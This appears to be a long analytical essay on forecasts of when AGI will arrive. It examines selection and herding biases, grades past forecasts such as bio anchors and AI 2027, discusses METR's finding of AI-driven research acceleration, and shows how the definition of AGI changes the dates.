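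Published forecasts can misrepresent a field when groups with different expectations don't publish in proportion to their size, even if nobody lies or reasons badly. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on AGI and expect it in 20 years, while the other 950 expect it in 40. If half of the AGI researchers publish a forecast and only 2% of the others do, there will be 25 forecasts of 20 years and 19 of 40. The median published forecast is then 20 years, although 95% of the field expects 40. In the real data, AGI researchers made almost a third of the statements since 2000, though they were a small minority of AI researchers.

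People with something exciting to say are also more likely to say it in public. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey dates tended to be about a decade later. The comparison is rough, with one survey's date two years earlier than the matching statements and another's 23 years later.

AGI researchers may also have named earlier dates because they understood the problem better. AI Impacts says it can't rule this out, and the gap between the groups would look the same either way. Later events give some support to the optimists. The AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey, for example, expected AI to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics decades later than it did. Moving that forecast later to correct for the researchers' optimism would have made it less accurate.

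### Who answers surveys

A survey can reach people who would never volunteer a prediction, but its results include only those who reply. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2040. Of the 170 replies, 115 (68%) came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted.

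The conferences attracted very different people. Seventy-two replies came from AGI conferences in Oxford, whose participants were committed to building general AI. Another 43 came from a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki, where many participants were critical of grand claims about AI. The median date for even odds was 2040 in the AGI group, 2048 in the philosophy group, and 2050 both for members of a Greek AI association and for the hundred most cited AI researchers. Without the AGI group, the overall median would lie between 2048 and 2050, so the choice of conferences made a difference of about ten years at most.

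People who refused to answer are a harder problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two came from highly cited researchers, who expected human-level AI earlier than the rest of their group. Three answers are too few to show what the other non-respondents thought, especially since people as hostile as Dreyfus would be the least likely to reply.

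A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares surveys of AI researchers to polls of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but that doesn't show that most philosophers do. The commenter suspects a milder version of the same effect in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, which had a response rate of only about 17%.

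The survey that skeptics favor, in which 76% doubted that scaling would produce AGI, has similar weaknesses. AAAI (2025), which ran it, reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them mainly affiliated with universities and 19% with companies. Participants could choose their topics, and about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on AI with a physical body, where AAAI warns about self-selection. The 76% may therefore describe the views of far fewer than 475 people.

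The survey result is also dated. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported it alongside remarks that benchmark scores had plateaued and that OpenAI's rumored GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, and the time horizons METR measures have since grown faster than before. Even at the time of the survey, according to Live Science, respondents saw promise in "reasoning" models, which use more computing power on each answer.

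Experts in surveys still tend to give later dates than the forecasters who make the news. *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, another forum post, analyzes several surveys and puts the median expert's chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Shane Legg gives an earlier date, but bias can't be the whole reason, because he is forecasting Minimal AGI, a much easier target than full automation.

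### Who stays for the whole argument

Forecasters sometimes tell skeptics that nearly everyone who has studied the arguments carefully ends up agreeing with them. The economist Philip Trammell has explained why this agreement may mean very little, and *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes him at length.

Trammell imagines people encountering an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments, and how convincing each person finds them depends partly on their quality and partly on chance. Those who aren't convinced lose interest and leave. The rest raise objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and again either leave or stay.

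Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a case made in five rounds of argument, and in each round 60% of the audience accepts the argument and the rest leave. About 78 people remain at the end. Only they have heard and accepted the whole case, so a poll of people who have "engaged with the arguments" would find them unanimous, even though more than nine in ten of the original audience left unpersuaded. They can also truthfully say of any skeptic that most people who heard the argument she rejected found it convincing. The same unanimity can arise whether the claim is true or false, so an outsider learns little from it.

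A LessWrong user called 1a3orn adds that a group can benefit from a bad argument near the start of its case, because it drives away critics who would have refuted the later arguments. An absurd opening in a scam email works similarly, since only the most gullible people reply.

Another user, Raemon, objects that a listener can do better than count who agrees. Over about four years, he read what critics of arguments about AI risk had written and found that many had not understood or addressed the main points. Noosphere89 accepts this as limited evidence for the arguments. A commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* objects on different grounds, suspecting that systematic bias rather than chance selected the believers, which would be a reason to trust their agreement even less. If chance had selected them, the commenter argues, one more good counterargument should change many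 of their minds, but people with fringe beliefs are usually very hard to persuade.

Trammell's argument applies best to a long chain of reasoning in which each step needs judgment, such as the case for AI that improves itself without limit. It applies less well to METR's chart. Naam and Fithian studied the chart in detail and had serious criticisms of it, so not everyone who knows it well is a believer.

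### Borrowed dates

Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence if they took their dates from one another. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong said whom they deferred to on AI timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra. Those who named themselves may still have borrowed from others. One user admitted that hearing Cotra's and Daniel Kokotajlo's dates had strongly influenced views that felt independent.

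Counting borrowed forecasts as separate evidence can make people far too confident. If an expert is three times as likely to predict that AGI will come soon when that is true as when it is false, hearing the prediction should raise a listener's estimate from 20% to about 43%. Hearing it from five such experts should raise the estimate to about 98% if they each reached that view independently, but only to 43% if four of them copied the fifth.

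A partial remedy is for people to say where their dates come from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests wording for this, including a statement that the speaker has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust. On the forum page *Broad timelines*, one forecaster describes leaning toward a personal view when stating probabilities, to avoid "deference cascades". Taking other people's opinions into account would make this forecaster's range of dates a bit wider and the median later. Readers who collect such forecasts get more independent evidence, but no single forecast reflects its forecaster's full opinion.

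Forecasters can also share sources without copying a date. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers and funders often work in the same few buildings and are friends or partners outside work, and it warns that people in such a bubble can mistake groupthink for truth. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has spent more than $205 million on preparing for transformative AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. These ties don't make METR's measurements wrong, but forecasters who read the same METR chart and discuss it with each other have not confirmed it independently.

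### Skeptics are selected too

A commenter on *Survey of AI safety* points out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, so a survey of those leaders will miss them. Many people who worry about AI's present harms call themselves AI ethicists instead. By the same reasoning, a survey of AI ethicists would miss many people who expect AGI soon.

Universities may have lost their optimists in a similar way. AAAI reports that AI researchers increasingly work for companies, where they can more easily get the hardware they need. Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. If many such people leave, the academics who remain will be more skeptical on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

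This is plausible, but neither AAAI nor Transformer compared the beliefs of those who left with those who stayed. People also leave for money, since the average computer science doctoral student receives about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The mix of workplaces would have affected AAAI's result most if every company researcher thought scaling would work. In that case, about 94% of everyone else doubted it, assuming the people who answered the question about AGI had the same mix of workplaces as the whole survey. A sample made up half of company researchers would then have contained 47% doubters instead of 76%. The true effect is probably much smaller, but the 76% figure depends to some extent on whom AAAI reached.

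Trammell's argument also applies to skeptics. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of AI safety researchers as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics who stopped listening never heard the later arguments, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence about whether those arguments are right. Skeptics also defer to each other. If several left-wing magazines took their view of language models from Emily Bender, as Kagan-Kans argued, their judgments aren't independent.

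### How many years?

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, last updated in 2015, estimates that public forecasts are too early by less than a decade because of who chooses to make them, and by around two decades more when they come from especially optimistic groups. The second figure is close to an upper limit because it counts the whole gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers as bias rather than knowledge. Together the corrections come to nearly thirty years. They would move Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI from two to three years away to the late 2050s.

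But AI Impacts studied forecasts of events decades away, and the same correction may not suit a forecast of two years. If a typical forecast in its data dates from about 2010, AGI researchers expected to wait 23 years and other AI researchers 41, or 1.8 times as long. Multiplying Hassabis's forecast by 1.8 gives a wait of about three and a half to five and a half years, which puts AGI between 2030 and 2032.

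The right correction depends on what optimists get wrong. If they overestimate the speed of steady progress, their error should shrink as the goal gets closer, so it makes more sense to multiply the time they think remains. If they tend to overlook a missing idea, the delay could be decades however close the goal seems. Past forecasts can't show which mistake Hassabis is making, if either.

Neither correction can resolve some of the disagreements between forecasters. Kokotajlo's and Ege Erdil's forecasts are more than a decade apart mainly because they disagree about whether better AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips, and counting who holds which view can't settle that. The selection of forecasters also can't explain the growth in METR's time horizons.

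## Do forecasts change when the evidence changes?

Even a biased forecaster can correct a date once events contradict it. Critics who compare AGI forecasts to prophecy doubt that forecasters do this. Heaven, for example, thinks believers are unbothered when their deadlines pass. Forecasts published since the 1960s are a fair test of this charge.

The charge that forecasts ignore evidence is weaker when forecasters state a probability, name a measurement that would change it, revise the date later as well as earlier, and grade the forecast afterwards with the misses included. No single outcome refutes a probability, but people can still score it. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave AGI a 65% chance by some date scores 0.12 if it arrives in time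 and 0.42 if it doesn't. One who gave it 6% scores 0.88 if it arrives in time and 0.004 if it doesn't. Showing skill takes many scores, and AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters have to build a record on smaller predictions.

A forecaster who can foresee that next year's forecast will be later than this year's already has a reason to move the date now. A long run of revisions in the same direction, whether later or earlier, is therefore a bad sign.

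### Two dates that failed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that within a generation people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

Simon was plainly wrong by 1985. Minsky's prediction is vaguer, but a generation had certainly passed by the late 1990s, and no machine could then hold a sensible conversation. Neither man gave a probability or said what should have happened by the halfway point, so a reader in 1975 had no good way to tell whether Simon was on schedule. The one warning was that Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took almost forty.

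These predictions are poor examples of unfalsifiable prophecy, because events falsified them. They show that eminent researchers can be badly overconfident about AI.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on when developers could afford the computation AGI needs was much easier to check. It is usually called "biological anchors" because it estimated the computation needed from a weighted average of guesses drawn from biology. These included guesses based on the human brain and on the total computation of every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations. The report compared this requirement with the growth of "effective compute", which is the computation developers can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the report gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

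The blog's author, Scott Alexander, looked back at the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He drew on John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, so she had more or less foreseen the data center boom. But effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, not the roughly 3.6-fold she expected. Most of the difference came from algorithms, whose efficiency had tripled each year instead of rising by the 30% she assumed.

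An error in the annual growth rate compounds over time. Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow a trillionfold if it grows 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra took her rate of progress mainly from a paper on image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved about every 16 months. She then adjusted it toward slower progress. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching an old image classifier was an easy one. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of her forecasting model than on any other.

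The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted that admission and warned that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treated important variables as single numbers instead of ranges. Both critics examined a premise. Alexander contrasts them with people who say that forecasters are building hype or hoping to live forever. Those people did not find the error, and hype or hope should make a forecast too early, whereas Cotra's now looks too late.

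However, nobody can yet say how far off the 2052 median was. Alexander calls it twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, which may also be wrong. The estimate of how much computation AGI requires is also disputed. Alexander thinks it has held up well. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle this until AGI is built.

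### AI 2027 and its dates

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of its revisions. When its scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median for AGI to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Co-author Eli Lifland later said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that on the most important points the team had tried to describe what it thought most likely.

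The most likely year can come before the median, because a forecaster who allows for long delays spreads a lot of probability thinly over later decades. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that some newspapers compared the most likely year from its old forecast with the median from a new one, which exaggerated the delay, and that some implied the group had been confident of 2027.

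The table uses three targets. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when such a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

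| Date of forecast | Target | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about the gaps left after AI masters the benchmarks. Lifland: the group's model, with an allowance for its errors |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: no large jump in 2025, even with GPT-5. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
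| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were moving more slowly than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (had been late 2029) | Mid-2030 (had been early 2032) | Faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also cited the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' speed-up and company revenue |
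| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Some of the dates look more alike than they are because they refer to different milestones. In April 2025, Kokotajlo forecast AGI in 2028. A year later, he forecast an automated coder in mid-2028, and his median for AGI was about mid-2029, so the earlier forecast was bolder.

Some forecasters moved their dates later after GPT-5 because AI had not advanced as fast in 2025 as they had thought it might. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier seen good arguments that the year would bring very fast progress, perhaps with time horizons of 8 hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that this had not happened. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024, but companies had greatly expanded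 reinforcement learning without producing any very large jump. Kokotajlo broadly agreed and moved his median to the end of 2029.

Evidence of the same kind later moved the dates the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that new models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this second change makes the date about six months earlier, and he based it on his judgment rather than on a measurement of what an automated coder requires.

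### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario was less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix problems in real software. The best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

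The grade depends heavily on how it is calculated. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors led with a figure from the lower range. They also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. Time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version.

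By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had removed some older predictions from the evaluation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from dropping misses like the one on SWE-bench. But they also added new misses, because China's government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described and AI companies' security was weaker than predicted.

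The same update made the forecasts harder to refute. The group had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* announced that future dates would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Forecasting on that assumption is reasonable and arguably more useful. However, if a government restricts AI development in 2027 and a forecast date is missed, critics and forecasters will have to argue about what would have happened without the restriction.

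### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The sharp revision of November 2026 followed METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. It is unclear how well the result applies to messier work.

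Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and state its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic's public models don't clearly show the acceleration either. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at those models could see a single jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

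A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have already crossed its early warning threshold.

Cotra, who now works at METR, took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling would be a bigger change than it sounds:

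1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, a speed-up in algorithms requires the square of that speed-up in labor, or roughly four- to ninefold.
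3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labor needed to sustain it may now be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from AI. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate, but she calls that estimate very uncertain, and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was more than thirty years away.

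Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They called METR's report the biggest reason for their new dates and listed possible explanations for the model's failure. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AGI, as defined in the table, will arrive before 2028.

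That is a clear case of forecasters changing their minds because of evidence. It is less clear whether they changed them by the right amount. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration as low as 1.3-fold. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, so a result at the bottom of METR's range would have been little surprise to him. The group checked its new date with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But two of these used Anthropic's own figures on its staff's speed-up and on how many research tasks it had automated, so they aren't fully independent of each other.

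### How the skeptics did

N+1's *Large Language Muddle*, written for people in media and academia in response to alarm over what language models were doing to their work, predicted that progress would stall after GPT-5. That prediction fails on the most obvious measure, time horizons. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, four times as long as GPT-5's six months earlier. The magazine's defenders could say that "stall" meant something else, but it gave neither a measure nor a date, so its prediction was no better than Simon's and Minsky's by the standard they failed.

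Other skeptics hedged so much that nobody can grade their forecasts. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport argued that AI companies were seeing diminishing returns from making models larger and training them on more text, and had turned to narrower improvements made after that initial training. Kokotajlo also noticed the slowdown in initial training and said it had probably helped persuade him to lengthen his timeline in early 2025. Newport seems to have been partly right about the cause, but the narrower improvements have since improved AI much more than his title suggests. EDUCAUSE's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) suggested that language models "may be nearing their limits", a claim compatible with almost any outcome.

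The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been far more careful. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel. For many events, he predicted the earliest year they would happen, the latest year, or both. He has graded his predictions every year since, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was the seventh update. The next, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed.

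Even so, a person who grades his own predictions can grade them generously. Brooks had predicted that a widely recognized "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he later counted large language models as that thing. The timing fit his prediction, but language models are a form of deep learning.

In mid-2026 he retired the original tables because, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, few dates remained and many technologies had developed in directions nobody expected. He will continue to grade *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which run to January 2036. Most of his record concerns when products will work and spread, and he has often been right that this takes longer than enthusiasts say. That is a reason to expect delays between a successful demonstration and ordinary use, but much weaker evidence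 about what AI can do in a laboratory.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned Anthropic's vague forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 into one that people could check, then gave it about a 6% chance. A later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports that several models released around the beginning of 2026 did better than its author had expected, and that he revised his views. The 6% forecast can't be graded until the deadline passes.

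### Revising a forecast doesn't make it accurate

The record counts against the comparison with prophecy, at least for forecasters who publish their reasons. But someone who followed the mood of the field would also move their dates both earlier and later. Wiblin (2026) recalls that expectations of early AGI spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that by the second half of the year forecasts put AGI even later than they had before those models came out. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's delays fit this pattern. The two may have been responding to the same evidence as everyone else, to other people's opinions, or to both.

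Lifland's account suggests that both evidence and the people around him changed his forecasts. In July 2022 he moved his median for AGI from 2060 to 2050 because, he said, he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. In mid-2024 he moved it from 2038 to 2035, for reasons he now remembers only vaguely, but which partly involved "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing this explanation, which is a good description of herding. Lifland had once corrected in the other direction, assuming that people in AI safety were biased toward early dates or selected for expecting them.

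The revisions also look less balanced over the longer history than over the past two years. Kokotajlo's median, partly reconstructed from his other forecasts, went from 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. A forecaster who keeps being surprised in the same direction was probably adjusting too little each time. This suggests that for most of this period both men shortened their timelines too slowly, while critics usually accuse them of the opposite.

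Selective grading is another problem. Kokotajlo became well known partly for a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the essay in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote "He got it all right" before listing exceptions, such as a wave of AI propaganda that failed to appear. The essay was impressive, but if hundreds of people publish forecasts, a few will do well by luck, and readers will mostly hear about those few. A fairer test would collect every forecast from 2021 and have someone with no stake in the result grade them all.

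Even a fair test of this kind would mostly measure skill at predicting benchmarks, revenue and spending. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten defends trend forecasts by noting that Moore's law, US economic growth and the spread of solar panels have all followed their trends fairly well. But those forecasters were predicting the same quantity they measured, while AGI forecasts also depend on a step from benchmarks to AGI, and nobody has yet been able to test that step. The AI Futures Project admits that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

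The deadline for the group's latest forecast, a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, is at least close. But the group's definition of such a researcher depends on whether a company would rather give up its human researchers than its AI ones. Companies may never face that choice, and outsiders may not be able to tell which they would prefer.

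## Is AGI defined well enough to have a date?

Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI without knowing what would count as AGI, and by late 2026 people disagreed about whether it already existed. After OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). He had already said so once that year, when he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. That is an odd criterion, since a product can be popular without being general. Two months after Huang's second announcement, Shane Legg still placed even Minimal AGI in the future.

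Some researchers argue that the concept of AGI itself causes this confusion. If they are right, their argument casts doubt on the first of the five premises behind timeline forecasts, that the target can be specified.

### The choices inside a definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, start by treating intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy is describing the patient's body and also saying that it is in a good state. Similarly, people who call a behavior intelligent partly mean that it is worth being able to do, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities matter. A definition of AGI also implies a view about which machines are worth building. The three conclude that these are political and social questions, which people who define AGI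 often mistake for technical ones.

Some choices in defining AGI could move a forecast date by decades. The 2023 framework "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although they seem no harder to measure than mental tasks. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. Most definitions compare a machine with one person, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers comparing it with the combined intellectual ability of humanity. Other definitions require consciousness or human-like thinking, and a forecaster who accepts one of them can't give a date without a view on what consciousness is.

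People who agree on a general description of AGI can still weigh its parts differently. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were bad at arithmetic and often got facts wrong, so they must have thought these skills mattered less than translating or writing code. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig never explained why.

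This is a good argument that no definition of AGI is neutral, but AGI can have a date without a neutral definition. A poverty line depends on a judgment about what everyone should be able to afford, but once officials have drawn it, statisticians can count the people below it. Each precise definition of AGI can likewise have its own date, and no further fact makes one of those dates the real one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people whom AI will affect to help decide what counts as AGI. That might produce a fairer definition, but it wouldn't make any particular ability arrive sooner or later.

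### What wording did to a survey

The survey by Grace and colleagues gives a rough measure of how far wording can move a date. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, they described the topic vaguely and paid $50 for a response. About 15% took part. The survey software randomly gave 1,714 of them the question about every task and another 774 the question about every occupation. The first group's date for even odds was 2047, and the second group's was 2116. Because the questions were assigned at random, the gap is unlikely to come from the second group being more skeptical.

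The gap is also the opposite of what the definitions imply. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post, explains that Grace meant "task" to cover anything people do, which makes an occupation a complicated task. Machines that could do every task could then do every occupation, so the date for tasks should be the later one. But respondents put the date for occupations later than the date for tasks, by 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023.

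Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

- Respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.
- Those asked about occupations first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go.
- Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
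- Respondents may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions said to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The idea about physical work fits badly with the jobs respondents expected to be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, followed by science, health care, management and the arts, with construction and repair outside the top five.

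A mistake in a recent review gives some support to the idea about adoption. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment, though respondents were told to ignore deployment. Language models drafted most of the review and human researchers checked it. If the checkers missed that mistake, AI researchers filling in a survey could easily have made it too.

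Answers to another survey question suggest that 2116 is the less reliable figure. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered during their careers. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. But none of these numbers directly measures what researchers believe, because turning the answers into a single curve takes judgment, both in fitting each person's answers and in combining them (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

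Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025 that her team had run a 2024 edition of their survey and would publish the results soon. In the spring of 2026, a different panel answered a much more precise question, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts considered a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a human. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected this in 2050. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the odds reach 50% in roughly the late 2050s.

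Even with a precise definition, the experts were unsure of the date. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, they gave it a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, a range of 26 years. Their answers may already be out of date. They expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. By September, Ramez Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours.

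### Past, near or distant

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides data for testing this definition. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks taken from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and more than 70% by the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030.

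Three people could agree about everything the models can do and still date AGI differently, because they interpret the charter and these results differently. One takes "most" to mean more than half and accepts any adequate piece of work, so she concludes that AGI arrived by 2024. Another wants a system that rarely fails at text-based work and expects AGI around 2030. The third points out that success here meant only "minimally sufficient quality", that the charter's word is "outperform", and that none of the tasks involved lifting, driving or repairing anything. He can't get a date from the study, and may well think AGI is decades away.

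The definitions behind the best-known dates differ in similar ways:

| Source | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | An agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can | Probably before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
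| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if this century |
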